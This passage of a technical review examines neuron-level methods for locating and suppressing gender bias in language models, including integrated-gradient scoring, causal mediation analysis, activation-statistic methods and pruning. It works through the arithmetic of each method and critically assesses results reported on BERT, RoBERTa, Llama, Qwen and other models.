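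$$\mathrm{IG}^2_j = m_j \int_0^1 |G|'(\alpha m_j)\, d\alpha \;\approx\; \frac{m_j}{20} \sum_{k=1}^{20} |G|'\!\left(\tfrac{k}{20}\, m_j\right)$$

where $|G|'$ is the gradient of the absolute gap with respect to the activation. The sum on the right replaces the integral with 20 evenly spaced steps. As a procedure:

1. Choose a sentence that gives no factual gender, such as "The gender of this lonely person is ___", and the two words to compare.
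2. Run the model and record every neuron's activation at the position where the model predicts the missing word. In BERT that is the blank. In a left-to-right model it is the last position of the prompt.
3. Set one neuron to 1/20 of its activation, run the model again and compute the gradient of the absolute gap with respect to that neuron. Repeat at 2/20, 3/20 and so on up to the full activation.
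4. Average the 20 gradients and multiply by the original activation.
5. Do this for every neuron. Take the highest score in any layer, multiply it by 0.2 and keep all the neurons that score at least that much.
6. Set the activations of these neurons to zero whenever the model runs. Liu and colleagues call this step Bias Neuron Suppression.

Group words that the model splits into several tokens need an extra rule. For GPT-type models, the code library *knowledge neurons*, an open reimplementation of the 2021 method, repeats the calculation for each token of the answer and averages the results. It also offers a filter that Liu and colleagues' procedure lacks. The filter compares several wordings of the same fact and keeps the neurons that enough of them share, with a default threshold of 50%.

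A small example shows the arithmetic. Suppose "she" and "he" are the only possible next words, and the log-odds of "she" are 0.2 plus the activation of one neuron, whose normal value is 2. With the neuron off, the log-odds are 0.2, "she" has a probability of 0.550 and the gap is 0.100. With it on, the log-odds are 2.2, the probability is 0.900 and the gap is 0.800. Four steps are few enough to do by hand:

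| Share of the activation | Activation | Probability of "she" | Gradient of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.5 | 0.668 | 0.443 |
| 2/4 | 1.0 | 0.769 | 0.356 |
| 3/4 | 1.5 | 0.846 | 0.261 |
| 4/4 | 2.0 | 0.900 | 0.180 |

The gradients average 0.310, so the score is 2 × 0.310 = 0.620. With twenty steps, the score is 0.685, and the exact integral is 0.701. Using only the gradient at the full activation would give 2 × 0.180 = 0.359, about half the exact value.

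### What the score measures

The exact value in the example, 0.701, is also the gap with the neuron on minus the gap with it off (0.800 − 0.100, before rounding). This always holds when only one neuron varies. Substituting $u = \alpha m_j$ in the integral gives

$$\mathrm{IG}^2_j = \int_0^{m_j} |G|'(u)\, du = |G(m_j)| - |G(0)|$$

Taken literally, the formula is an inefficient way to do an ablation. One run with the neuron switched off gives the exact answer, while the procedure above needs 20 runs and backward passes to approximate it.

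The identity also shows two weaknesses in the score. First, the gap is absolute, so a neuron that changes a 30-point lead for "he" into a 30-point lead for "she" scores zero, even though it shifts the signed gap by 60 points. *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (Gamboa, Feng and Lee, 2026) avoids this by using a signed gap, the probability of the stereotypical word minus that of the other. Second, the score uses probabilities, although both papers call it a "logit gap". If an ablation cuts "she" from 10% to 1% and "he" from 5% to 0.5%, the gap falls by 90% while "she" remains twice as probable as "he".

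### Scaling a whole layer at once

Gradients save time only if each backward pass covers many neurons. The usual shortcut is to scale all the activations in a layer together, from 0 to their normal values, and compute every neuron's gradient at each step. With 20 steps for each of its 12 layers, BERT-base then needs 240 passes per sentence, compared with 737,280 when neurons are varied one at a time. Liu and colleagues describe only the one-neuron version and don't say whether their code takes the shortcut. Without it, their 193,800 prompts would have required about 143 billion passes for BERT alone.

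In the later study, Gamboa and colleagues must have scaled many neurons together rather than one at a time. They scored all the neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 4,289 sentence pairs in 8.78 hours of computing on A100 graphics processors. Scaling one neuron at a time would have taken 39 billion passes, or more than a million a second, which is far beyond what an A100 can do with a model of this size.

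Whole-layer scaling makes the scores in a layer add up to the gap with the whole layer on minus the gap with it off, but a single neuron's score no longer equals the effect of switching off that neuron. For example, if two neurons each add 2 to the log-odds of "she", on top of 0.2 from the rest of the model, switching off either one lowers the gap by only 0.17, because the other still makes "she" very likely. Whole-layer scaling gives each a score of 0.44, which is arguably an improvement because it detects neurons that can stand in for each other.

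The shortcut can lead to more bias when neurons oppose each other. Suppose neuron A adds 2 to the log-odds and neuron B subtracts 2. They cancel, and the gap is 0.10 in favour of "she". Switching off A alone would produce a gap of 0.72 in favour of "he", so the literal formula gives A a score of −0.62. Under whole-layer scaling, A and B cancel at every step, so the gradient stays at 0.495 and A scores 2 × 0.495 = 0.99. A program that suppresses the highest-scoring neuron would pick A and make the model about seven times as biased, in the opposite direction.

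Opposing neurons are likely to be common, since gated neurons can push in either direction. A practical safeguard is to use the fast scores only to draw up a shortlist, then switch off each neuron on it individually and measure the gap. For 500 neurons, this takes 500 runs per sentence. Switching off the whole list together is also worthwhile, because the combined effect isn't simply the sum of the individual effects.

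### What the method found in BERT and RoBERTa

Liu and colleagues tested three models that fill in blanks: BERT, RoBERTa (a later model of the same kind) and FairBERTa, a version of RoBERTa trained on text rewritten to counter stereotypes. They built 193,800 prompts by combining 17 templates, 600 adjectives and 19 pairs of groups. Half the adjectives are negative and half positive, with 100 of each in basic, comparative and superlative form. The only gender pair, "female" and "male", accounts for 10,200 prompts. These test whether a model links gender with being lonely, lazy or clever. They don't mention nurses or guards, so the neurons found may not include those behind occupational stereotypes.

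To check the neurons they had found, they tried suppressing them and doubling their activations, and did the same to equal numbers of randomly chosen neurons. In FairBERTa, for gender with negative adjectives, suppressing the neurons they had found reduced the gap by 22.98%, and doubling their activations increased it by 29.05%. Changing the random neurons had hardly any effect.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a neuron's exact score is how much the gap shrinks when the neuron is switched off. Suppressing high-scoring neurons on the same kind of prompt should therefore reduce the gap almost by definition. Random neurons are also an easy comparison, because most neurons have little effect on any given word. Neurons with equally large activations would have been a harder comparison. The doubling result is stronger evidence, because the score's definition doesn't guarantee it.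 Even after suppression, 77% of the gap remained.

On average, a gender prompt in BERT had 1.09 bias neurons, the fewest of the nine kinds of bias tested. Ethnicity had the most, with 14.57. The low number for gender partly reflects the threshold. A cut-off at 20% of the highest score always keeps the top neuron, as long as its score is positive, so 1.09 is close to the lowest average the method can produce. One neuron usually scored more than five times as high as any other, but this doesn't show that BERT keeps its gender bias in a single neuron, because thousands of weaker neurons could together contribute more. *Mitigating Biases for Instruction-following Language Models via Bias Neurons Elimination* (2024) also reports reducing bias by removing very few neurons, in some cases only three.

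The neurons were fairly stable when the wording changed, but few stayed the same when the subject changed. For ethnicity in BERT, an average of 10.97 of the 14.57 neurons stayed the same when only the template changed, but only 0.34 did when the groups or the type of adjective changed. For physical appearance in RoBERTa, even changing the template left only 1.13 of 3.17 neurons in common. Reducing gender bias in general will therefore probably require neurons from many kinds of sentence.

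### Why the neurons cluster in the last layers

Most of the bias neurons were in the last three of the 12 layers. The final layer held 55.7% of them in BERT and 36.4% in RoBERTa. In FairBERTa, the final layer held only 26.4%, while the first two layers held 26.0%, compared with 2.9% in RoBERTa. RoBERTa and FairBERTa had nearly the same total number of bias neurons. Liu and colleagues suggest that retraining on counter-stereotypical text works by moving bias neurons away from the output, where they do the most harm. This is a guess based on one pair of models, and "moving" is imprecise because retraining changes every neuron. Gamboa and colleagues also found bias neurons concentrated in the last two of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's 32 layers.

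Part of this pattern arises because the method scores neurons only at the position of the missing word. In "The gender of this lonely person is ___", an early neuron may turn loneliness into a hint about gender at the word "lonely", and attention then carries that hint to the blank. The method never scores the neuron's activity at "lonely". At the blank, the early layers have little relevant information to use until attention brings it in. The clustering is therefore good evidence about where the model turns a gendered hint into a word, but much weaker evidence about where the association arises.

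### The StereoSet results and the baseline that failed

Liu and colleagues then ran StereoSet's fill-in-the-blank items with the neurons suppressed. For their baseline, Union_IG, they used ordinary integrated gradients to find the neurons behind each of the two group words separately, and then suppressed both sets.

| Model | Version | Stereotype score (ideal 50) | Language modelling score (ideal 100) | ICAT |
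|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | original | 56.93 | 87.29 | 75.19 |
| | Bias Neuron Suppression | 52.78 | 86.64 | 81.82 |
| | Union_IG | 51.01 | 31.47 | 30.83 |
| RoBERTa-base | original | 62.46 | 91.70 | 68.85 |
| | Bias Neuron Suppression | 57.43 | 91.39 | 77.81 |
| | Union_IG | 53.82 | 30.61 | 28.27 |
| FairBERTa | original | 58.62 | 91.90 | 76.06 |
| | Bias Neuron Suppression | 53.44 | 91.05 | 84.79 |
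| | Union_IG | 52.27 | 37.36 | 35.66 |

Bias Neuron Suppression moved the stereotype scores of BERT and FairBERTa about 60% of the way to 50, and RoBERTa's about 40%, while lowering their language modelling scores by less than one point. These results are more convincing than the change in the gap, because StereoSet wasn't used to choose the neurons. But they cover StereoSet's other subjects as well as gender, so they don't show how much gender bias fell.

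Union_IG came closest to 50 in all three models, but it badly damaged them. A language modelling score of 31.47 is below the 50 that random choice gets under StereoSet's original scoring. This happens because the separate scores pick up every neuron that helps the model produce a group word at all. Suppose a neuron raises the probability of "female" from 10% to 40% and that of "male" from 10% to 38%. Ordinary integrated gradients give it scores of 0.30 and 0.28, among the highest in the model, but its gap score is only 0.02. Removing it does little for fairness and takes away the model's ability to produce gendered words. However, the comparison doesn't keep the number of suppressed neurons equal, so some of the damage may come from removing more of them.

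AutoDebias, an older method that retrains the model, had a milder form of the same problem. It lowered BERT's stereotype score to 53.03 and its language modelling score to 50.74.

### The same score in larger models

Gamboa and colleagues applied the signed version to three instruction-tuned models, again with 20 steps. They suppressed the 500 highest-scoring neurons instead of using a threshold. They tested the models on BBQ in four languages. Their bias score averages the 150 stereotypes that were strongest in each model before suppression, giving more weight to the strongest. They measured the damage to the models with multiple-choice questions on general knowledge.

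| Model | Bias score before | Bias score after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.47 | 0.07 | 53.5% | 43.2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.60 | 0.47 | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 0.39 | 0.29 | 41.0% | 39.5% |

The bias score fell by 85% in Llama, 22% in Gemma and 26% in Olmo. Llama also lost the most accuracy, 10.3 points, so at least some of its improvement probably comes from damage to the model, because a model that answers BBQ at random has a bias score of zero. The researchers also selected the stereotypes that scored highest beforehand, which exaggerates the improvement, since almost any disturbance would tend to lower extreme scores. To estimate roughly how much, we can compare a second set of neurons, which the researchers chose by how often they fire. Suppressing those lowered the score by 20% in Llama, 1% in Gemma and 5% in Olmo,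 so the gradient method did find neurons that matter more.

### Attribution in two directions

In *Bi-Directional Bias Attribution*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICLR, Lin, Li and colleagues object that IG² compares only two groups at a time and depends on someone guessing which words will trigger a stereotype. Their method builds on IG² but uses a calculation on the model itself to select the trigger words, which they call cues.

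GPT-4 first suggests adjectives and nouns that might carry stereotypes. The researchers put each word into templates such as "The gender of this ___ person is" and average the model's probabilities for each group across the templates. They then compute the entropy of these averages, $H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, which is high when the probabilities are even and low when one group dominates. An even split between male and female has an entropy of 0.69, and a 90/10 split has 0.33. The researchers use the words with the lowest entropy as the cues.

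For gender in Llama-3.1, the top five adjectives were "gentle", "nurturing", "sensitive", "soft" and "sweet", all stereotypically associated with women. Entropy measures only how lopsided a prediction is, so nothing in the procedure ensures that stereotypes about men are included too. A better procedure would rank the words that lean each way separately and take equal numbers from both lists.

Forward attribution is used to find the units that make the model infer a group from a cue. It uses the integrated-gradient method but replaces the gap with $1/H$, which rises as the model's prediction concentrates on one group and works for any number of groups. But $1/H$ has no upper limit, so a few extreme sentences can dominate the average. It is 1.4 for an even split, 3.1 for 90/10 and 17.9 for 99/1.

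Backward attribution starts from the group. The model sees one sentence about a man and an otherwise identical one about a woman, and has to choose a cue word for each. The quantity to attribute is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of probabilities:

$$\mathrm{JSD} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{man}} \,\|\, \bar p) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{woman}} \,\|\, \bar p), \qquad \bar p = \tfrac{1}{2}(p_{\text{man}} + p_{\text{woman}})$$

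The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. The JSD is zero if the model chooses cue words with the same probabilities for men and women. If the model gives "gentle" a probability of 80% for women and 40% for men, and one other word has the remaining probability, the JSD is 0.086.

What Lin and colleagues call neurons are entries of the finished residual stream, just before the final word matrix, rather than feed-forward neurons. The method ranks these entries by their average score and fixes the top 10% to 40% at a constant between −2 and 2. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 such entries, so even the mildest setting overwrites about 410 of them for every word the model produces, a much broader intervention than switching off one or two neurons. For gender in that model, the forward version set the top 10% to 2 and the backward version set the top 20% to −1.

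They chose the last layer because first-layer scores were far smaller, about 17,000 times smaller for forward attribution on gender in Llama-3.1. But a small score doesn't necessarily mean a small effect. In Llama-3.2, first-layer scores were about 90 times smaller, yet overwriting first-layer entries lowered the stereotype score for gender from 82.40 to 70.97, nearly as far as the 69.60 reached by overwriting last-layer entries.

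### How the two methods compare

Lin and colleagues tested both versions and IG² on Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. The table gives their results for gender. The WinoBias columns use a version of the test in which the model fills in the pronoun. The gap is the percentage of stereotypical choices minus the percentage of anti-stereotypical ones, and "other" is the percentage of answers that were neither.

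| Model | Method | Stereotype score | Language modelling score | WinoBias gap | WinoBias other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | none | 77.34 | 100.0 | 25.26 | 0.00 |
| | IG² | 77.34 | 100.0 | 14.64 | 0.00 |
| | forward | 68.75 | 100.0 | 5.06 | 0.00 |
| | backward | 69.84 | 98.44 | 1.02 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.2 | none | 82.40 | 97.66 | 91.42 | 0.00 |
| | IG² | 44.71 | 66.41 | 0.25 | 13.39 |
| | forward | 69.60 | 97.66 | 18.68 | 0.00 |
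| | backward | 67.46 | 98.44 | 3.04 | 0.00 |
| Mistral | none | 72.36 | 96.09 | 22.47 | 0.25 |
| | IG² | 76.03 | 94.53 | 2.28 | 0.76 |
| | forward | 68.33 | 93.75 | 17.93 | 0.75 |
| | backward | 68.33 | 93.75 | 12.38 | 0.76 |

IG² gave inconsistent results. It left Llama-3.1's StereoSet scores unchanged, badly damaged Llama-3.2 and made Mistral slightly more stereotyped, but it also produced the smallest WinoBias gap in Mistral, with almost no increase in other answers. The newer method was more consistent, but its stereotype scores of 67 to 70 are still far from 50. These scores also come from few test items. The gender scores for Llama-3.1 are multiples of 1/128, which implies a test of 128 items, so the fall from 77.34 to 68.75 is a net change of 11 answers.

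On the gender questions in BBQ, the methods performed about equally well on Llama-3.1. Averaged over ambiguous and disambiguated questions, accuracy was 76.9% for the original model, 78.2% with IG², 78.4% with the forward version and 77.8% with the backward version. On Llama-3.2, IG² again reduced average accuracy sharply, from 72.1% to 42.1%.

The comparison favours the newer method because Lin and colleagues tuned it, searching 20 combinations of share and constant for each StereoSet subject. The scores in their search tables for the settings they adopted match the headline results, but the tables may simply show test scores, since they say they tuned and tested on separate halves of StereoSet, except for religion, which had too few items. They also did not always choose the setting with the best stereotype score. Another combination would have given Llama-3.1 a better score for gender,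 59.32, but a lower language modelling score, 92.19. The older method was designed for BERT and would probably also have benefited from some tuning. Its 0.2 threshold may keep too few neurons to matter in a model with 458,000, which would fit both the unchanged scores here and the large effect that Gamboa and colleagues got from suppressing 500. Trying several numbers of neurons, such as 10, 50, 100 and 500, is safer than relying on the threshold.

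Lin and colleagues also overwrote randomly chosen entries with the same settings. In Llama-3.1 this left the WinoBias gap at 25.65 with the forward settings and 19.70 with the backward ones, so the choice of entries clearly mattered. In Llama-3.2, random changes reduced the gap from 91.42 to 53.59 and 56.57, a drop of roughly 40% without any attribution, which contradicts their conclusion that random changes don't reduce bias at all. Careful cue selection didn't always help either. Leaving it out didn't change the size of the backward version's gap in Llama-3.1, and it made the forward version's gap slightly smaller in Llama-3.2.

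The best evidence for the backward version comes from the biographies in Bias in Bios. The typical gender difference in true positive rates (the root mean square across occupations) fell from 28.50 to 6.53 points in Llama-3.1, while overall accuracy fell from 72.4% to 71.2%. In Llama-3.2, the difference fell from 25.61 to 10.48 points and accuracy rose from 71.5% to 75.0%. IG² barely changed the difference, leaving it at 27.83 points in Llama-3.1 and 25.13 in Llama-3.2.

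## Finding the neurons by how they fire and by intervention

Gradient methods estimate what would happen if a neuron's activation changed. Researchers can also make the change and measure the result, which is slower but needs no approximation. Or they can record which neurons respond differently to text about women and text about men, without looking at the model's predictions. This takes little compute, but the results are easy to misread because a neuron can respond to gender without affecting what the model writes.

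### Copying a neuron's value between sentences

Causal mediation analysis comes from statistics. Suppose a drug gives patients headaches, so they take aspirin, which also affects their disease. The method separates the drug's direct effect on the disease from its effect through the aspirin. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) treats a change of word as the drug and a neuron as the aspirin. Several later studies of gender bias build on this work.

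Their measure $y$ is the probability of the anti-stereotypical pronoun divided by that of the stereotypical one. In their example, the model continues "The nurse said that" with "he" 3.1% of the time and "she" 22.4%, so $y$ is 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the probabilities are 31.5% and 2.4%, and $y$ is 13.1. For a neuron $z$, they define three effects:

$$\text{total} = \frac{y_{\text{man}}}{y_{\text{nurse}}} - 1, \qquad \text{indirect} = \frac{y_{\text{nurse},\, z=z_{\text{man}}}}{y_{\text{nurse}}} - 1, \qquad \text{direct} = \frac{y_{\text{man},\, z=z_{\text{nurse}}}}{y_{\text{nurse}}} - 1$$

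The total effect here is 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. To get the indirect effect, the researcher runs the nurse sentence but gives one neuron the value it has in the man sentence. If that raises $y$ from 0.14 to 0.154, the neuron's indirect effect is 0.10. For the direct effect, the researcher runs the man sentence but holds the neuron at its value from the nurse sentence. If $y$ is then 12.0, the direct effect is 84.7.

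Vig and colleagues combined 17 templates with 169 professions and ran the resulting 2,873 sentences through several sizes of GPT-2. They use "neuron" to mean an entry of the residual stream at the profession word, not a feed-forward neuron. GPT-2 small has roughly 10,000 of these, counting the embedding. Changing the most influential 4% had as large an effect as changing all of them, and 57% of that 4% were in the embedding or the first layer. The average total effect was 112, compared with 0.12 in a model with random weights. Most of that average came from stereotypically female professions, which averaged 129, while stereotypically male ones averaged 15.

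They also concluded that neurons amplify each other, because the separate indirect effects in GPT-2 small added up to only 4.0. Part of this gap comes from measuring effects as ratios, which compound. If 100 neurons each raise $y$ by 5%, their separate effects add up to 5, but together they multiply $y$ by 131. Vig and colleagues report that their results hold under other measures too, so the neurons may also interact to some extent.

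A bigger difficulty is that "man" is male by definition. Copying a neuron's value from "man" into "nurse" shows that the neuron can carry gender, but its usual value at "nurse" may contribute nothing to the stereotype, in which case switching it off wouldn't reduce the bias. *Interpreting Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a better design for this purpose, which swaps activations between jobs with opposite stereotypes, such as "entrepreneur" and "librarian".

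Copying values one neuron at a time takes a separate run for every neuron. Attribution patching, which *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) uses to find neurons for various tasks, estimates all the effects at once:

$$\text{score} = (m_{\text{original}} - m_{\text{alternative}})\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial m}$$

Here $m$ is the neuron's activation in each of the two sentences and $L$ is the quantity of interest, such as the log-odds of "she". A neuron scores high only if its activation differs between the sentences and the output is sensitive to that activation. Scoring every neuron in the model takes two forward passes and one backward pass. Because the score uses a single gradient, it can still miss a neuron where the output has levelled off.

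### Methods borrowed from languages and styles

Researchers who work from firing statistics often start with LAPE (language activation probability entropy), a method for finding neurons that serve one language. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, ran 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text per language through several models. For each neuron, they recorded the share of tokens $p_k$ in language $k$ on which it fired, rescaled the shares to add up to 1, and computed the entropy:

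$$\text{LAPE} = -\sum_k p'_k \log p'_k, \qquad p'_k = \frac{p_k}{\sum_j p_j}$$

For gender, a neuron that fires on 60% of tokens in feminine sentences and 6% in both masculine and neutral ones has an entropy of 0.57, while one that fires equally often in all three has an entropy of 1.10. Tang and colleagues kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy, provided they fired often enough in at least one language. In the largest Llama 2 model, the threshold was 51.5% of tokens.

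The method works well for languages. Switching off that model's Chinese neurons lowered GPT-4's rating of its Chinese answers from 4.30 to 2.46 out of 10, compared with 4.18 for random neurons. But every word of a Chinese text is Chinese, whereas a sentence about a woman may have only two feminine words. A neuron that fires only on "woman" and "she" fires on about 10.5% of the tokens in a 19-token sentence. A 51.5% cut-off would reject it, even though its entropy is zero, the best possible value.

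LAPE also cannot tell whether a neuron in a gated model is adding its output vector or subtracting it, because it counts the neuron as firing whenever the gate is open and ignores the sign of the second reading. *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2025) points out that the scores depend on which categories the researcher compares. A neuron that fires equally on "he" and "she" but rarely on "they" looks unspecific in a two-gender comparison and fairly specific in a three-gender one.

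Lai, Hangya and Fraser (2024), in *Style-Specific Neurons for Steering LLMs in Text Style Transfer*, found that LAPE separates styles poorly. Nearly 95% of the neurons it picked for Democratic and Republican political writing were the same. Their own method, sNeuron-TST, selects the neurons with the largest activations in each style and discards any selected for both. When they switched off the "polite" neurons in a Llama 3 model and asked it to make polite text impolite, its success rate rose from 14.8% to 19.4%. The writing also became less fluent, and perplexity (a measure of how poorly another model predicts the text) rose from 92 to 105.

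Large activations are also a poor guide to a neuron's function, because many neurons that activate strongly do so on all kinds of text. When Dai and colleagues selected neurons by activation alone, pairs of unrelated facts shared an average of 1.92 neurons, out of about four per fact. With gradient scores, the average was 0.09.

### Three genders and three measures

*Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (You, Nikeghbal and Diesner, 2026) looks for feminine, masculine and neutral neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B. It introduces two datasets. InclusiveGender has 8,600 sentences per category, which GPT-4o wrote from lists of gendered terms and their neutral equivalents. One example is "An adman noted that he admired his colleague's honesty." GCGender has 4,176 shorter sentences. The gendered sentences come from an earlier dataset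 that ChatGPT wrote around stereotyped adjectives, and Llama-3.3-70B wrote the neutral versions. Two annotators checked 200 sentences from each dataset and found that at least 95.5% matched their labels.

For each neuron and gender $g$, You and colleagues compare activations on $g$ with those on the other two genders combined, written $\neg g$:

$$d_g = \frac{\mu_g - \mu_{\neg g}}{\sqrt{(\sigma_g^2 + \sigma_{\neg g}^2)/2}}, \qquad \Delta_g = \log\frac{p_g}{1-p_g} - \log\frac{p_{\neg g}}{1-p_{\neg g}}, \qquad r_g = \frac{\mu_g - \mu_{\neg g}}{|\mu_{\neg g}| + \epsilon}$$

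Here $\mu$ is the mean activation, $\sigma^2$ its variance, $p$ the share of tokens with a positive activation, and $\epsilon$ a small constant that prevents division by zero. The three measures are Cohen's $d$ ($d_g$), the difference in the log-odds of firing ($\Delta_g$), and the difference in means relative to the other genders' mean. You et al. rescale and combine them into one exclusivity score, then assign each neuron to the gender for which it scores highest. The neuron must also have $d_g \geq 0.5$ and $\Delta_g \geq 0.7$, and fire on at least 8% of that gender's tokens. For example, a neuron that fires on 12% of feminine tokens and 6% of the others has a $\Delta_g$ of 0.76, which meets the 0.7 threshold.

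The first test is surprisingly hard on simple gender detectors. If a neuron fires at a constant strength on a share $q$ of feminine tokens and never elsewhere, then

$$d = \sqrt{\frac{2q}{1-q}}$$

Sentences in InclusiveGender average 19 tokens. With two feminine tokens in a sentence of that length, $d$ is 0.485, so this perfect detector narrowly fails. With three, $d$ is 0.61 and it passes. The procedure therefore favours neurons that stay active for several tokens, such as those that track a character's gender after the word "woman".

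Either way, these neurons respond to gender that the sentence states openly. InclusiveGender's sentences use words like "policewoman" and "she" rather than describing nurses of unstated gender. Even in GCGender, the labels follow the person's stated gender rather than the stereotype. The neurons the method finds may also produce occupational stereotypes, but You and colleagues did not test this with a stereotype benchmark.

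### What keep-only masking changed

To test the neurons, You and colleagues asked each model to rewrite sentences in a target gender. They ran each model once as usual and once with keep-only masking, which switches off the neurons assigned to the other two genders. For a feminine target, it masks the masculine and neutral neurons. They then measured the terms for each gender as a share of all words. If the masking works, the target's share should rise or stay the same while the other two fall.

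The changes below, in percentage points, are calculated from the shares they report before and after masking.

| Model | Dataset | Target | Masculine terms | Feminine terms | Neutral terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | InclusiveGender | feminine | −0.04 | +0.17 | −0.09 |
| | | masculine | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.12 |
| | | neutral | −0.03 | −0.01 | +0.23 |
| | GCGender | feminine | −0.01 | +0.06 | −0.05 |
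| | | masculine | +0.18 | +0.12 | +0.17 |
| | | neutral | −0.02 | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| Llama 3.1 | InclusiveGender | feminine | −0.33 | +0.89 | −0.04 |
| | | masculine | +0.33 | +0.65 | −0.10 |
| | | neutral | −0.02 | 0.00 | −0.31 |
| | GCGender | feminine | −0.02 | +0.10 | −0.01 |
| | | masculine | +0.76 | −0.38 | −0.02 |
| | | neutral | 0.00 | 0.00 | +0.01 |

Every change is under one percentage point, and most are under 0.2. The largest, for feminine rewrites in Llama, amounts to about one extra feminine term in every eight sentences. Seven of the twelve settings fully meet the test, and three of the four neutral ones fail. The paper's summary table shows nine successes instead of seven. It lists the feminine change for Llama's masculine InclusiveGender rewrites as −0.65, but the share rose from 0.89% to 1.54%. The summary for Qwen's masculine GCGender rewrites doesn't match the detailed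 shares either.

LAPE and sNeuron-TST usually caused larger shifts, often in the wrong direction. For feminine rewrites of InclusiveGender in Qwen, the feminine share fell by 4.00 points with LAPE and 3.80 with sNeuron-TST. Much of that fall comes from longer answers. With sNeuron-TST, the average rewrite grew from about 26 words to 54, while its number of feminine terms rose slightly, from 2.10 to 2.27. The mask had damaged the model's ability to return a single rewritten sentence. In Llama, however, sNeuron-TST did reverse the genders, cutting feminine terms from 1.10 to 0.66 per answer and doubling masculine ones.

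The comparison doesn't show that exclusivity scores pick better neurons, because the methods may have masked very different numbers of them, and masking no neurons would cause no unwanted shifts. You et al. didn't mask random sets of the same size, which would have settled this.

The results also seem sensitive to the choice of thresholds. In a check on GCGender with a feminine target, raising the minimum firing rate from 8% to 10% turned a 0.07-point gain in feminine terms into a 0.10-point loss. The figures for the chosen thresholds exactly match the main result for Qwen, so the researchers seem to have compared thresholds on the final test sentences.

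The human ratings are more favourable. Two annotators judged 200 rewrites from each condition without knowing which was which. The share that expressed only the target gender rose from 85.4% to 99.0% for one annotator and from 86.9% to 94.4% for the other. Ratings improve when a rewrite becomes consistent, even if the number of gendered words barely changes. For example, the unmasked model wrote "The police said she", and the masked one wrote "The policewoman said she".

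The annotators disagreed about whether masking preserved the meaning. One rated it preserved in 100% of masked rewrites, up from 98.0%, while the other's figure fell from 93.4% to 85.9%. In one masculine rewrite, "The chairwoman announced her decision to the board members" became "The man communicated his decision to the board", which omits that the person was the chair.

### Fairness Pruning and the missing sign

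Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López (2026), in *Fairness Pruning*, needed far less text. They wrote 70 pairs of English prompts and 100 of Spanish, covering age, gender, physical appearance, race or ethnicity, and religion. The two prompts in a pair differ only in one attribute, as in "A [man/woman] approached the officer on the street. The officer assumed". A neuron's BiasScore is the average size of the difference between its activations on the two prompts:

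$$\text{BiasScore} = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{p \in P} \left|\, \bar m^{(1)}_{p} - \bar m^{(2)}_{p} \right|$$

where $P$ is the set of pairs and $\bar m$ is the neuron's mean activation over all the tokens of a prompt. Martra and colleagues then set the weights of the top 1 to 40 neurons to zero in Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B and Salamandra-2B, a model with more Spanish in its training data. Forty neurons are 0.031% of the feed-forward neurons in the smallest model.

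After cuts of 5 and 20 neurons, Llama-3.2-1B kept an average of 99.49% of its original scores on five tests of language and knowledge. The average excludes the 40-neuron cut. Percentages of the original score also make losses look small when a model starts near chance. In the worst result, the model kept 97.93% of its original score on a science test, a loss of 0.77 points, or about 6% of its margin over guessing.

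The effects on bias were erratic. These are the BBQ scores for religion, where positive values mean stereotyped answers:

| Model | Neurons cut | Ambiguous questions | Disambiguated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0 | 5.33% | 3.74% |
| | 1 | 5.00% | 4.76% |
| | 5 | 3.67% | 4.63% |
| | 40 | 6.67% | 6.62% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0 | 6.00% | 3.84% |
| | 5 | 6.67% | 4.00% |
| | 20 | 1.50% | −1.67% |

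Cutting 40 neurons from the smaller model increased both scores. Martra and colleagues attribute this to the absolute value in their formula, which hides whether a neuron pushes towards the stereotype or against it. As with the whole-layer gradient scores, a cut may remove a neuron that was cancelling out the bias. Cutting more neurons can therefore help or harm, depending on which ones are cut.

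Chance may explain some of the pattern too. The scores on ambiguous questions are all multiples of 1/600, which suggests there were 600 of these questions. A drop from 5.33% to 3.67% would then mean that the excess of stereotyped answers over anti-stereotyped ones fell from 32 to 22. An unbiased model that named someone in 540 of the 600 questions would often show a gap of about 23 in either direction by chance. Comparing the same questions before and after a cut is more sensitive than this, but Martra and colleagues don't report significance tests or the effect of cutting random neurons. The change in the 3B model, about five points on both kinds of question, is the best evidence that the neurons matter.

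BiasScore also ignores a neuron's output vector. The neuron with the highest religion score in the 1B model scored 32% higher than the next, but removing it alone only raised the overall ambiguous score from 1.70% to 1.82%. Martra and colleagues think the rest of the network compensated. Alternatively, the neuron may react strongly to religious words but add little that affects the answers.

The evidence on gender is thin, and it produced the weakest signal of the five categories in all three models. The researchers ablated gender neurons only in Salamandra-2B and don't report a separate score for gender. They show one continuation that changed, for a Spanish prompt about a girl who wants to be a pilot. Before the ablation, the adults in the model's text felt sorry for her. Afterwards, they thought it was a great idea but couldn't imagine the little girl flying.

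### Why the studies disagree about layers

You et al. found 78.4% of Qwen's gender neurons for InclusiveGender in the first six of its 28 layers, mostly in the first three. The figure for Llama was 47.3%. Martra et al. found the strongest signal in the last layer in all 30 combinations of model, language and category. The gradient studies of BERT also pointed mostly to the last layers.

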